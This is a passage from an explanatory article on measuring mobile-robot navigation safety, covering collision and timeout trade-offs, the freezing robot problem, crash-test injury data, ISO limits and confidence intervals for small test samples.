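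Merging also discards how much contact there was. In VLN-SAFE with sliding, successful episodes accounted for 1.2% to 42.1% of each program's collision steps, so most of the contact happened in failed runs. Halving the contact in those runs would not change a merged score.

A merged score also doesn't reward keeping a safe distance. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars that it couldn't detect. With a penalty only for collisions, the arm learned to pass 9.6 millimetres from the pillars. Adding a penalty for coming close raised that to 47.9 millimetres. When Hao increased the pillars' radius from the 30 millimetres used in training to 55, the first version reached its target safely in under 10% of trials and the second in over 88%. Although Hao tested an arm, the same reasoning applies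 to mobile robots. A program can earn a perfect merged score with almost no margin for error, then start hitting things when somebody moves a chair a few centimetres.

*RVN-Bench*, by Lee, Heo and colleagues, also ends a run at the first collision, but it records collisions and timeouts separately, so the cause of a failure isn't lost. It also reports collisions per kilometre beside the success rate. In its simulated test, a program called DD-PPO reached its first goal in 88.6% of episodes, though it had been nearly perfect in earlier tests that ignored collisions.

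They also drove a physical robot through an office and a house, with 20 episodes for each of three versions of another program. The versions differed only in their training data.

| Training data | Reached the first goal | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|
| real recordings | 30% | 223.5 |
| simulation | 60% | 196.4 |
| both | 75% | 191.4 |

The success rate more than doubled from the first version to the third, but collisions per kilometre fell by only 14%. Even the best version hit something about every 5 metres. The robot had probably learned mainly to head for its goal more directly, so that it often arrived before it hit anything, rather than to avoid obstacles.

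If a run can safely continue after a bump, testers can publish two success rates, one that ignores contact and one that counts any run with contact as a failure. The dirty-success rate can be calculated from these two. For the model with 71.04% and 37.92%, it is 1 − 37.92/71.04, or 47%. Testers still need separate counts of contact in failed runs and of runs that ended because the robot was stuck.

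## Whether a robot that avoids contact gets stuck more often

Two extreme cases suggest that lowering either the hard failure rate or the bump rate raises the other. A robot that never moves never bumps into anything, but all its runs time out. A robot that shoves chairs out of its way may rarely get stuck, but its bump rate will be very high.

But contact also causes hard failures, because a robot can jam against whatever it hits. Avoiding contact can therefore make a robot get stuck more or less often, depending on whether its runs usually fail with it hesitating in front of obstacles or pressed against them.

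### The freezing robot problem

The best-known argument for a trade-off comes from research on robots in crowds. Trautman and Krause (2010) describe the "freezing robot problem" in *Unfreezing the Robot*. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planning software rates every route forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

The software predicts where each person nearby will walk over the next few seconds. Because these predictions are uncertain, it marks off a region of floor for each person, and the region grows the further ahead the software predicts. It also treats each person's path as independent of other people's paths and the robot's. In a dense crowd, the marked regions merge until they cover all the floor ahead. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, a 2018 paper, calls this an uncertainty explosion.

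The regions can grow quickly. Suppose the software knows a pedestrian's position and velocity exactly, but allows for an unknown acceleration with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second squared. After $t$ seconds, the standard deviation of the predicted position is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 \times t^2$ metres, which is 1 metre after two seconds and 4 metres after four. The navigation software in *DUGM-R* (Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues, 2026) makes the same allowance, but caps the spread at 0.8 metres along the pedestrian's direction of travel and 0.3 metres across it.

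Trautman and Krause argue that the problem has little to do with the predictions for individuals or their uncertainty. For example, three people might walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 3 metres wide. If each person is 0.5 metres wide and they are evenly spaced, they leave four gaps of about 0.38 metres, which are too narrow for a robot 0.4 metres wide. Even if the software predicts all three paths perfectly, it finds no way through. But one of the three would probably step 20 centimetres to the side, and the robot would fit. The software misses this because it assumes that people's paths don't depend on what the robot does.

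On this view, freezing is usually a mistake rather than something safety requires. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) notes that a workable path typically exists. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues) reports 488 test runs in real crowds of a program that expects people to cooperate, and concludes that modelling cooperation is critical for both safety and efficiency.

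A robot that expects people to step aside risks hitting those who don't. *Frozone* (2020) doesn't rely on people moving. It identifies pedestrians who might box the robot in and steers around them early, though it aims only to reduce freezing in crowds of up to one person per square metre. *L2B* (2020) lets the robot ask people to make way.

A crowd can also slow a robot badly without stopping it. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites a threefold loss of performance at 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre. In separate tests, robots didn't freeze completely until the density reached 0.55. If a slowed robot still arrives in time, the delay shows up only in its journey time.

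### Fewer collisions but more timeouts in a simulated hospital

Feng and colleagues' results appear to show a strong trade-off between avoiding contact and getting stuck. They tested each navigation program on the same 90 tasks in a simulated hospital with furniture and pedestrians. A run ended in success, in a timeout after 200 seconds, or in a "collision", which meant coming within about 10 centimetres of an obstacle.

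The table shows six of the programs, ordered by collision rate. Nav2 is a widely used open-source navigation package. MPPI is a controller that simulates many short movements before choosing one. DWA is an older controller that searches the speeds and turns the robot can reach. DUGM is the group's own program, which maps where obstacles may move. Its recovery mode takes over when a second network predicts a collision within about four seconds.

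| Program | Success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 27.8% | 65.6% | 6.6% |
| DRL-VO | 38.9% | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| DUGM | 68.9% | 25.6% | 5.6% |
| DWA | 51.1% | 15.6% | 33.3% |
| DUGM with recovery | 76.7% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Nav2 with MPPI | 35.6% | 3.3% | 61.1% |

Nav2 collided in three runs and timed out in 55, while DUGM with recovery collided in 12 and timed out in nine. Nav2 therefore had nine fewer collisions but 46 more timeouts, so it is the better choice only if a collision is at least about five times as bad as a timeout.

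This pattern arises partly because each run had only one outcome, so a run that ended in a collision couldn't also time out. DRL-VO had no timeouts, but it might have had some if its runs had continued after a collision.

Nav2's result may also reflect its settings more than caution in general, because Feng and colleagues didn't tune the existing programs for this test. Nav2 averaged 0.114 metres a second in its successful runs, against 0.138 for DUGM with recovery, so it may have timed out in some runs because it was slow rather than stuck.

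DUGM with recovery had fewer collisions and fewer timeouts than DWA, so fewer collisions did not always come with more timeouts. Adding recovery to DUGM reduced collisions from 23 to 12 out of 90 runs but increased timeouts from five to nine. Successes rose from 62 to 69.

The group then drove a small physical robot through eight corridors, offices and reception areas, with 24 runs per program and a 45-second limit. DUGM alone had five collisions and no timeouts. With recovery, it had one collision and three timeouts. In all three timeouts, the robot reached its goal after the limit, so these runs would have succeeded with a longer limit.

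### Few collisions and no successes in a warehouse

*IndustryNav* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose AI models as drivers in 24 simulated warehouses with moving forklifts and workers. Its "collision ratio" is the share of a robot's actions that involve a collision, averaged over runs, so it isn't a bump rate. Runs continue after a collision.

In one warehouse, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a collision ratio of only 1.77% but failed all four tasks. This doesn't show that caution caused the failures. In one of them, the model drove down the wrong aisle and finished 18.4 metres from the goal. GPT-6 Astra had an even lower collision ratio in the same warehouse, 0.96%, and completed two of the four tasks.

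Across all the warehouses, GPT-5.6 Sol had the fewest collisions but succeeded in only 20.8% of tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 59.4%, with a collision ratio of 4.85%. When Li and colleagues removed Gemini's record of its last five steps, its success rate fell to 9.4% and its collision ratio rose to 7.4%. The record had helped it avoid repeating moves that had already failed.

In their tests of two purpose-trained programs, PPO, which learns by trial and error, reached more goals than DAgger, which learns by copying a route planner. PPO also had the higher collision ratio in warehouses where the programs had trained (19.0% against 16.1%), as a trade-off would predict, but the lower ratio in unfamiliar ones (25.5% against 29.6%). Each comparison covers only 24 tasks, so the evidence is weak, but it doesn't suggest that reaching more goals always means hitting more things.

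### A guard that reduced collisions and freed stuck robots

The best evidence against a fixed trade-off comes from VLN-SAFE, the simulated test that compared sliding with blocking. Pham, Luong and Le added a guard between the navigation program and the simulated robot. The guard needs no training, leaves the program unchanged, and checks each forward command, which it can cancel for either of two reasons.

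The first is a stall veto. If the robot moves less than 1 centimetre on a forward command, the guard stores its position and heading. It then vetoes any later forward command from almost the same position and heading. This stops the robot from pushing repeatedly against the same obstacle, but only after it has hit the obstacle once.

The second is a depth veto. The guard uses distance images from cameras all round the robot to work out how much clearance it would have at the end of the next step, and vetoes the step if that would be under 5 centimetres. This can prevent the first contact, but it misses places where the simulator blocks the robot although the cameras show no surface.

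After a veto, the guard looks for the smallest turn, up to 90 degrees either way, that leaves room for two steps. It turns the robot, tries one step and returns control to the program. If no direction has enough room, it just turns the robot towards the most open space.

A guard like this could cause the freezing robot problem by vetoing every direction, so Pham, Luong and Le limited the depth veto. After three depth vetoes in a row, the guard lets flagged steps through until the program proposes a clear one. After 12 depth vetoes in an episode, it lets all flagged steps through.

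The table shows results for five programs with blocking on. Each cell gives the figure without the guard, then with it. The last two columns are averages per episode.

| Program | Success | Success without contact | Collision steps | Collision events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 50.5% → 57.4% | 29.1% → 39.2% | 18.1 → 3.2 | 2.60 → 2.65 |
| ETPNav | 41.5% → 52.2% | 28.3% → 37.9% | 21.1 → 3.0 | 2.15 → 2.51 |
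| OmniNav | 31.4% → 60.7% | 16.2% → 27.0% | 18.7 → 7.1 | 3.36 → 6.27 |
| StreamVLN | 27.7% → 50.1% | 22.8% → 29.7% | 201.5 → 6.8 | 46.78 → 6.29 |
| CMA | 12.1% → 24.7% | 9.3% → 12.7% | 299.8 → 6.3 | 3.63 → 5.78 |

The guard removed 62% to 98% of collision steps and raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. Episodes in which the robot had been stuck without the guard accounted for 79% of the extra successes for StreamVLN and 93% to 100% for the others. CMA's timeouts fell from 62.8% of episodes to 11.1%, and StreamVLN's fell from 52.9% to 1.1%. These robots had mostly been getting stuck because they kept driving into things, so reducing contact also reduced hard failures.

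Even so, the number of collision events rose for ETPNav, OmniNav and CMA, because the guard breaks one long push into several short contacts. When Pham, Luong and Le merged events within 12 commands of each other, every program had fewer events with the guard than without it.

The dirty-success rate is misleading here too. For StreamVLN, it rose from 17.6% to about 41% with the guard, even though the robot also completed more runs without any contact. The rate rose because the guard enabled the robot to finish many runs it would otherwise have failed after hitting something, and these counted as successes with contact.

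Pham, Luong and Le also tested parts of the guard separately on ETP-R1.

| Version of the guard | Success | Success without contact | Collision steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50.5% | 29.1% | 18.1 |
| stall veto only | 57.6% | 29.1% | 4.4 |
| depth veto only | 52.9% | 39.2% | 13.2 |
| both | 57.4% | 39.2% | 3.2 |
| both, with 10 cm of clearance | 59.1% | 47.0% | 2.3 |
| both, with perfect knowledge of obstacles | 62.6% | 61.3% | 0.2 |

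The stall veto accounts for the rise in success but doesn't add any runs without contact, because it acts only after a bump. The depth veto accounts for all the extra runs without contact but adds little to success. Raising the required clearance from 5 to 10 centimetres improved both measures, so the more cautious robot was also more successful in this test.

One change to the guard did produce a trade-off. When it combined the last eight distance images instead of using only the latest, successes without contact rose from 39.2% to 44.1%, but overall success fell from 57.4% to 55.2%. Overall success fell because the older images left outdated obstacle points on the guard's map, so it blocked steps that were safe. With perfect information about obstacles, the robot did better on both measures.

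That result may not carry over to crowds, because VLN-SAFE has no moving people. In a crowd, even perfect predictions of people's movements don't prevent freezing if the software ignores cooperation. Pham, Luong and Le also haven't tested the guard on a physical robot, where drift in the estimated position could make the guard miss places where the robot had already stalled.

With sliding on, the robot rarely got stuck, so the guard had little to fix. The success rate changed by less than one percentage point for the four programs tested, while the rate of success without contact rose by 4.1 to 12.4 points.

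### How a collision penalty can make a robot timid

A trade-off can also come from training. Suppose a program earns a reward $G$ for reaching the goal, loses $C$ for a collision and loses $T$ for a timeout. The robot faces a narrow gap. If it goes ahead, it collides with probability $p$ and otherwise reaches the goal. If it waits, it times out. Going ahead earns more on average when

$$(1-p)G - pC > -T, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{G+T}{G+C} .$$

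Feng and colleagues used a reward of 60 for reaching the goal and penalties of 100 for a collision and 40 for a timeout. Leaving aside the rewards and penalties that build up at every step, their robot should go ahead rather than wait for a timeout if the risk of collision is below 62.5%. Raising the collision penalty to 1,000 to make the robot safer would lower that threshold to 9.4%. A robot trained that way might wait in front of almost every gap, which would make its collision rate look excellent.

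Removing the timeout penalty has a similar effect, lowering the original threshold from 62.5% to 37.5%. Several training schemes have no timeout penalty. In the 2021 study, for example, a robot received zero reward for standing still. But if the timeout penalty is larger than the collision penalty, the robot scores higher by moving than by waiting, however high the risk of a collision.

The effect of learning from collisions is less predictable in practice. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* that mixing recordings of collisions into the training data can make a program either too cautious or less safe. In their simulations, doing so raised collisions from 12.3% to 14.8%, though that rise is smaller than the spread they report, and timeouts stayed at 4.4%. Their method uses the collision recordings only to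 judge how dangerous a situation is, and learns which actions to take from successful runs. It reduced collisions without lowering the success rate.

Practice at recovering from contact can also help. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, a program lost 10 points for every collision in training but could continue in the same room after the first. In an unfamiliar room, where any collision counted as failure, it succeeded in 80% of runs, compared with 74% for a program whose training runs had ended at the first collision.

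### Reporting the two rates together

A developer can easily improve either rate without making the robot better. They can lower the bump rate by making the robot wait, or by shortening the time limit so that runs end before it has met many obstacles. They can lower the hard failure rate by lengthening the time limit or by letting the robot push through obstacles.

Testers should always report the success rate along with the other two rates. A robot that announces its arrival the moment it starts has a bump rate and a hard failure rate of 0%, since every run ends in a wrong stop.

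A small table of outcomes and contact contains all three. This one describes 100 invented runs that continued after any bump.

| Outcome | No bump | Bump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 52 | 18 | 70 |
| Wrong stop | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Hard failure | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

In the table, the success rate is 70%, the hard failure rate 20% and the bump rate 35%. Of the 20 hard failures, 15 included a bump, so this robot probably needs to keep further away from obstacles. If 15 of the 20 had happened without a bump, the robot would more likely have been freezing, lost or slow, and extra caution could make these problems worse.

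To compare several robots, testers can plot bump rate on the horizontal axis and hard failure rate on the vertical axis, with the success rate printed beside each point. A robot that is lower and further to the left than another is better on both measures. In a plot of Feng and colleagues' collision and timeout rates, DUGM with recovery would be better than DWA on both measures. It would be better than Nav2 on only one, so the choice between those two would depend on how much worse a collision is than a timeout.

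Testing a robot at only one setting doesn't show whether a developer has improved it or just made it more cautious. Testers can find out by running each version at several settings, such as clearances of 5, 10 and 20 centimetres, plotting hard failure rate against bump rate, and joining each version's points into a curve. If the new version's curve lies below and to the left of the old one's, the robot has improved. If the new points fall along the old curve, the developer has only exchanged bumps for hard failures, or the reverse.

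A plot of timeout rates against collision rates needs to use results from the same environment. In Wang, Cheng and colleagues' simulations, a program that copied demonstrations timed out in 12.0% of runs and collided in 3.3% in one environment, but timed out in 0.7% and collided in 30.7% in another. If these results were plotted as two different robots, they would appear to show a clear trade-off between caution and speed, even though the same program produced both.

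## From a bump to an injury

A high bump rate makes a robot sound dangerous, but most bumps don't hurt anybody. The expected number of injuries depends on three quantities:

$$\text{injuries per run} = b \times p \times h ,$$

where $b$ is the average number of bumps per run, $p$ is the share of bumps that involve a person, and $h$ is the chance that a bump with a person injures them. The bump rate gives information only about $b$. Someone who treats it as a measure of danger is assuming that a robot that hits furniture will also hit people, that hitting people hurts them, and that $p$ and $h$ don't fall as $b$ rises.

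### From furniture to people

We have good reason to doubt the first assumption. People move and usually get out of the way, and many robots have separate software for detecting them. In Van Der Meer and colleagues' simulations, the program with fewer collisions overall hit people more often, so testers should count collisions with people and objects separately.

But many causes of bumps don't depend on what the robot hits. A robot that cuts corners too tightly will scrape a door frame or a person leaning against the frame. A robot that can't sense anything behind it will reverse into a chair or a toddler. Furniture also can't step aside, so a robot's record with furniture may be a better guide than its record with alert adults to whether it would hit someone who hasn't noticed it.

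How far the first assumption holds therefore depends on why the robot bumps into things. A robot that mostly hits tabletops because its laser scans at shin height would probably still detect a standing person's legs, but one that brakes too late puts people at risk as well. Testing the link properly would require both rates for many robots in the same building.

### Speed, mass and energy

Whether contact hurts depends first on the robot's kinetic energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, where $m$ is its mass and $v$ its speed. A small research robot might have a mass of roughly 5 kilograms and move at roughly 0.5 metres a second. Its kinetic energy would then be 0.6 joules, about what it would gain by falling 1.3 centimetres.

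A reasonable mass for a delivery robot is 60 kilograms. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (Paez-Granados and Billard, 2022) describes a test machine of that mass as similar to commercial delivery and cleaning robots. At 5 mph (2.2 metres a second), a 60-kilogram robot has 145 joules of kinetic energy, about what it would gain by falling 25 centimetres. It is 12 times as heavy as the small robot but has more than 230 times the energy, because it is also moving faster and energy rises with the square of speed.

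The bump rate of 0.60 in the 2021 office test would be alarming for the delivery robot, but the office robot was so slow that it probably couldn't have injured anyone by running into them.

Energy alone doesn't determine the injury, though, because only part of it goes into the person's body. If the robot hits someone who is free to move, it pushes them along, and some of the energy remains as motion. The part that squashes the two together is $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2$, where

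$$\mu = \frac{m_r m_h}{m_r + m_h}$$

combines the mass of the robot, $m_r$, with the mass of the person, $m_h$. For a 60-kilogram robot and a 15-kilogram child, $\mu$ is 12 kilograms, so at 2.2 metres a second about 29 of the 145 joules go into the contact. More than doubling the robot's mass to 133 kilograms raises $\mu$ only to 13.5. (This treats the child as a single solid object. In reality, the part that the robot hits starts to move before the rest.)

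If the child's back is against a wall, the robot can't push them away, so nearly all 145 joules go into the contact. The motors may also keep pushing after the robot has stopped. Hard failures matter for safety here because some of the simulated robots in earlier tests kept driving forward against whatever had blocked them. This could be very serious if somebody were trapped between the robot and a cupboard.

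The shape and stiffness of the robot also matter. A force of 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram object, produces a pressure of 5 newtons per square centimetre when spread over 20 square centimetres. On a corner of half a square centimetre, the pressure is 40 times as high. Padding lowers the force by absorbing the energy over a longer distance. Absorbing 30 joules takes an average force of 1,500 newtons over 2 centimetres, but 300 newtons over 10 centimetres.

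*Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports that researchers have struck pig skin, which resembles human skin, to find which combinations of mass, speed and shape cause wounds. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that injury specialists also study how far the tissue deforms and how fast it accelerates. A single measure such as energy can't represent all of these factors.

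### Crash tests with a child and an adult dummy

Paez-Granados and Billard ran their tests at a Swiss car-crash facility. They used Qolo, a mobility device for people who can't use their legs. On its own, it weighed 60 kilograms and stood in for a service robot. With an adult dummy on board, it weighed 133 kilograms, like an occupied wheelchair or e-scooter. A rail system drove it at a constant speed into a standing dummy of either a 15-kilogram child aged about three to five or an 81.5-kilogram man. A flat plate of hard nylon on the device hit the dummy.

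The tests included 14 impacts on the child dummy and five on the adult dummy, mostly at 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 metres a second. The top speed is that of a head-on collision between a robot and an adult both moving at ordinary walking pace.

| Part struck | Machine | Measure | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's head | 133 kg | head injury criterion | 10 | 44 | 549 |
| Child's chest | 60 kg | chance of serious injury | not significant | not significant | 32% |
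| Child's chest | 133 kg | chance of serious injury | not significant | not significant | 51% |
| Adult's lower leg | 133 kg | chance of a broken shin bone | 8% | 15% | 33% |

The head injury criterion is a score based on how strongly the head accelerates over 15 milliseconds. Car safety testers treat 500 as the limit, where the chance of a serious injury is about 5%. The child's score of 549 corresponds to a 14% chance.

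When the speed increased from 1.5 to 3.1 metres a second, the machine's energy rose about fourfold but the head score rose more than twelvefold. By contrast, at 3.1 metres a second, the 133-kilogram machine had more than twice the energy of the 60-kilogram one, but the peak force on the child's chest was almost the same, at 1.27 and 1.26 kilonewtons. The heavier machine compressed the chest further, by 27.6 millimetres instead of 23.4, which accounts for the higher injury estimate.

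In computer simulations of head impacts, Paez-Granados and Billard likewise found that mass made little difference above 20 kilograms. Covering the robot in rubber reduced the head score by up to 93%.

The tests didn't include 5 mph, but their results allow a rough estimate. A curve through the two faster head impacts gives a score of about 170 if the robot hits a child standing still. A robot's own speed limit doesn't cap the speed of the collision, because the child may be moving too. If the child is walking towards the robot at 1.1 metres a second, the score is about 680, well over the limit for that score.

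Even slow contact can injure people, which supports the second assumption, that contact with people causes harm. In the tests, the machine had an 8% chance of breaking the man's shin at only 1.0 metre a second, and Paez-Granados and Billard estimate that the risk would be nearly twice as high for women over 70. The tests showed no significant risk of serious injury to the child's head or chest at 1.5 metres a second or less.

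The fall may do more harm than the collision with the robot. The child dummy's head hit the ground hard enough to probably cause a serious injury in seven of 14 trials, and the adult's did in one of three. The robot's speed made little difference because the fall causes the head injury. A dummy can't catch itself or regain its balance, so these figures don't show how often a bump would knock a real person over. But they suggest that even a gentle bump could badly hurt someone who is unsteady on their feet.

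The estimates are also rough because the researchers used only one child dummy and one adult dummy, ran few repeats, and had to scale the child's injury probabilities from adult data. They couldn't assess some injuries to the brain and internal organs.

### What the ISO standards require

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes separate safety standards for service robots and industrial robots. The current edition of the service robot standard, ISO 13482, appears to be *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers robots that travel at up to 20 kilometres an hour and fetch things, physically assist people or carry them. Manufacturers have to identify the hazards and reduce the risks to an acceptable level. However, ISO warns in the standard's scope that no complete, internationally recognized data on pain or injury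 from impacts existed at the time of publication.

ISO members began voting in August 2024 on a draft replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024). ISO still lists the final draft as in the approval phase, although the certification company Intertek already advertises a webinar on a 2026 edition in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. Anyone buying a certified robot should check which edition the certificate cites.

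The 2024 draft covers both professional and personal service robots and has a section on collisions. It defines contact as zero distance between the robot and an object or person, so a near miss doesn't count. It calls any contact that the manufacturer permits "allowed contact", which a tester could use to separate deliberate touches from bumps. It defines a "hazardous speed" as one that creates an unacceptable risk, but the definition doesn't include a number.

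Neither edition fully covers robots in public spaces. Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021), in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, argue that the 2014 edition doesn't adequately protect pedestrians and bystanders, because it assumes that a street has the same hazards as a home or office. They point to crowds, unwritten rules about personal space, and people who deliberately misbehave around robots. The 2024 draft sets no requirements for robots in road traffic. It also leaves self-driving cargo transporters, which may include some delivery robots, to another standard.

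Collaborative robots are industrial robots that work beside people without a fence. ISO first published numerical limits on their contact with people in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains that ISO has since merged this specification into ISO 10218-2, whose current edition dates from 2025. That standard now formally requires force limits for robots that rely on them to protect people, but its table of pain thresholds for 29 regions of the body is in an annex provided only for information.

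There are separate limits for clamping, where the person can't pull away, and for a brief impact, where they can. For most parts of the body, the limit for a brief impact is twice the limit for clamping. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that the limit is no higher for a brief impact to the skull, forehead or face.

To see what a force limit means for speed, treat the body part as a spring with stiffness $k$. The energy needed to reach a force $F$ is $F^2/2k$, so the robot stays within the limit if

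$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 \le \frac{F^2}{2k}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad v \le \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}} .$$

Suppose the limit is 280 newtons, the stiffness is 25 newtons per millimetre, and a 60-kilogram robot hits an upper body of 40 kilograms. Then $\mu$ is 24 kilograms and the highest permitted speed is about 0.36 metres a second. A delivery robot at 5 mph moves at about six times that speed. It would have to slow down near people, have a much softer surface, or rely on not touching anybody.

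These limits are strict because they aim to prevent pain as well as injury. ISO/TS 15066 sets them at the onset of pain, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. They may still not prevent all pain, because volunteers in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* began to feel it below the limits. The volunteers could bear more than the limits allow, and very few of those who reached their maximum had any bruising, all of it minor.

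A robot could therefore exceed a pain limit without injuring anyone. The limits also don't apply directly to a robot in a hospital corridor or on a pavement. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), the companion standard for the robots themselves, covers only industrial environments. The limits are still a useful reference for a mobile robot, but they don't account for the risk of someone falling over.

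### When fewer bumps don't mean fewer injuries

The third assumption, that more bumps mean more harm, fails if the robots being compared hit different things at different speeds. Here are two invented robots:

| | Robot C | Robot D |
|---|---|---|
| Bumps per 1,000 runs | 400 | 20 |
| Share involving a person | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that such a bump injures the person | 0.1% | 10% |
| Injuries per million runs | 4 | 200 |

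Robot C might be a light machine that moves slowly and brushes against chairs, and robot D a heavy one that moves quickly through crowds but rarely touches anything. Robot D has one-twentieth as many bumps as robot C but causes 50 times as many injuries.

The bump rate is useful for comparing two versions of the same robot in the same building, which is how testers often use it. If new software halves the number of bumps and leaves the speed, the mass and the mix of obstacles unchanged, it should roughly halve the number of injuries too. Bumps are also much more common than injuries, so a tester can detect an improvement before anyone is hurt.

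This argument depends on the speed staying the same. Suppose better sensors halve the number of bumps, and the developer responds by raising the robot's speed from 1.0 to 1.5 metres a second. In the crash tests, that increase raised the chance of a broken shin from 7.7% to 14.9%. The expected number of broken shins would be almost unchanged, even with half as many bumps.

Testers can guard against this by recording the robot's speed at first contact, which is one of the measures Bae and colleagues define in their simulated kitchen test.

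### Passing a baby and passing a bin

A robot can also be dangerous without touching anything. If it passes 10 centimetres from a crawling baby at full speed and touches nothing, its bump rate for that run is zero, even though it could have hit the baby if the baby had reached out a hand.

Bae and colleagues designed their test, OSMA-Bench, to detect this. Its 625 tasks cover seven routes in each of five kitchen layouts. For each route and layout, they changed only the obstacle and always put it in the same place.

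The obstacles fall into three groups of six. Living things, such as a baby or a dog, call for the most caution because a collision could injure them and they might move. Fragile objects, such as a vase, call for less caution, and robust ones, such as a rubbish bin, call for the least.

The first main score is 1 minus the dirty-success rate. The second, the semantic sensitivity index, measures whether the robot is more careful around obstacles that need more care. One of the seven motion features it uses is the robot's smallest distance from the obstacle. The other six are the average and maximum of the robot's speed, acceleration and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes), each divided by the distance to the obstacle, while the robot is within 1.25 metres of it. For example, a robot driving at 0.4 metres a second has a speed value of 0.8 at half a metre from the obstacle and 1.6 at a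 quarter of a metre.

For each feature, route and layout, the index compares the three groups in pairs. If there are no ties, the score is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the expected order} - \text{pairs in the reverse order}}{3} .$$

Suppose a robot keeps an average of 40 centimetres from robust objects, 60 from fragile ones and 50 from living things. It correctly gives robust objects the least room, but it gives living things less room than fragile objects. Two of the three pairs are in the right order and one is reversed, so $\tau$ is 1/3. The index is the average of these scores. It is 1 if the robot always follows the expected order, −1 if it always reverses it, and about 0 if it ignores what the obstacle is.

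| Method | Successes without contact | Sensitivity index |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action models | 40.6% to 57.8% | −0.595 to −0.262 |
| PIVOT | 77.8% to 89.5% | −0.140 to 0.132 |
| VoxPoser | 94.9% to 99.5% | 0.169 to 0.493 |

Bae and colleagues calculated the index only from runs that succeeded without contact, so the bump rate was zero in every run used for the last column. Even in these runs, PIVOT moved almost the same way whether the obstacle was a child or a bin. VoxPoser did better, but the model with the highest contact-free share, 99.5%, had an index of only 0.254.

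The negative scores for the vision-language-action models suggest that these models were less careful around living things, but these scores are less certain. So few runs succeeded without contact in all four models that Bae and colleagues could use only six of the 35 combinations of route and layout.

Reducing collisions didn't necessarily make a robot more careful around people. In one experiment, a second AI model chose the safest of four possible movements for a vision-language-action model. The share of all runs that succeeded without contact rose from 37.9% to 44.6%, but the index fell from −0.06 to −0.20.

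Software can recognize what needs care and still fail to make the robot act on it. When Bae and colleagues asked a model called Qwen3.5-9B only for a suitable clearance and speed for each obstacle, its answers scored 0.98. When it had to write the whole driving program in VoxPoser, the values it chose scored 0.45 and the robot's motion scored 0.38. One reason was that each speed limit applied only within a certain distance of the obstacle, and the clearance kept the robot farther away than that, so the limits had no effect in any of the 625 tasks.

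Having the model choose the clearance first, and then a slow zone to fit it, raised the motion score to 0.58. The slow zone was now large enough to take effect in 59% of tasks. Success without contact fell from 98.6% to 95.7%.

The index is most useful alongside the actual speeds and distances, because it doesn't measure danger by itself. A robot that crept past everything at a safe distance would score about 0, while one that sped past a baby only slightly more slowly than past a bin could score 1. The obstacles also stayed still, but a real toddler might move.

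Extra caution can also cause hard failures. Bae and colleagues repeated the test of the improved program with different colours and materials in the kitchen. In 24 tasks, the robot succeeded without contact in one style of kitchen but failed in the other. The obstacle in all of these tasks was a child or an animal. The model had made the slow zone larger in these tasks, from an average radius of 106 centimetres to 130. Fifteen of the failures were timeouts without contact, but the limit was only 25 seconds, so the robot may have needed more time to pass safely.

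## How many trials are needed to trust a low failure rate

A test of 50 runs may miss a rare failure, such as hitting a child. Common failures are also hard to measure in so few runs. A robot with a long-run rate of getting stuck in 14% of runs could easily get stuck in four of 50 runs one week and ten of 50 the next, with no change in the robot or the building.

### The uncertainty in the 2021 figures

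A 95% confidence interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the measured one. If testers calculated such an interval after every test, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. One version, the Wilson interval, works well for small numbers of trials. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which reports results from ten trials per task, gives its two ends as

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} ,$$

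where $n$ is the number of trials, $\hat p$ is the measured rate and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In the 2021 office test, seven of 50 trials ended in hard failure, so $\hat p$ is 0.14 and the formula becomes

$$\frac{0.14 + 0.038 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.0024 + 0.0004}}{1.077} = \frac{0.178 \pm 0.104}{1.077} ,$$

or about 7% to 26%.

| 2021 result | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hard failures, all paths (7 of 50) | 14% | 7% to 26% |
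| Runs with a bump, leaving out hard failures (26 of 43) | 60% | 46% to 74% |
| Hard failures, path E (4 of 10) | 40% | 17% to 69% |
| Hard failures, path A (0 of 10) | 0% | 0% to 28% |

The intervals for paths A and E overlap, even though the robot never got stuck on one and got stuck in 40% of its runs on the other.

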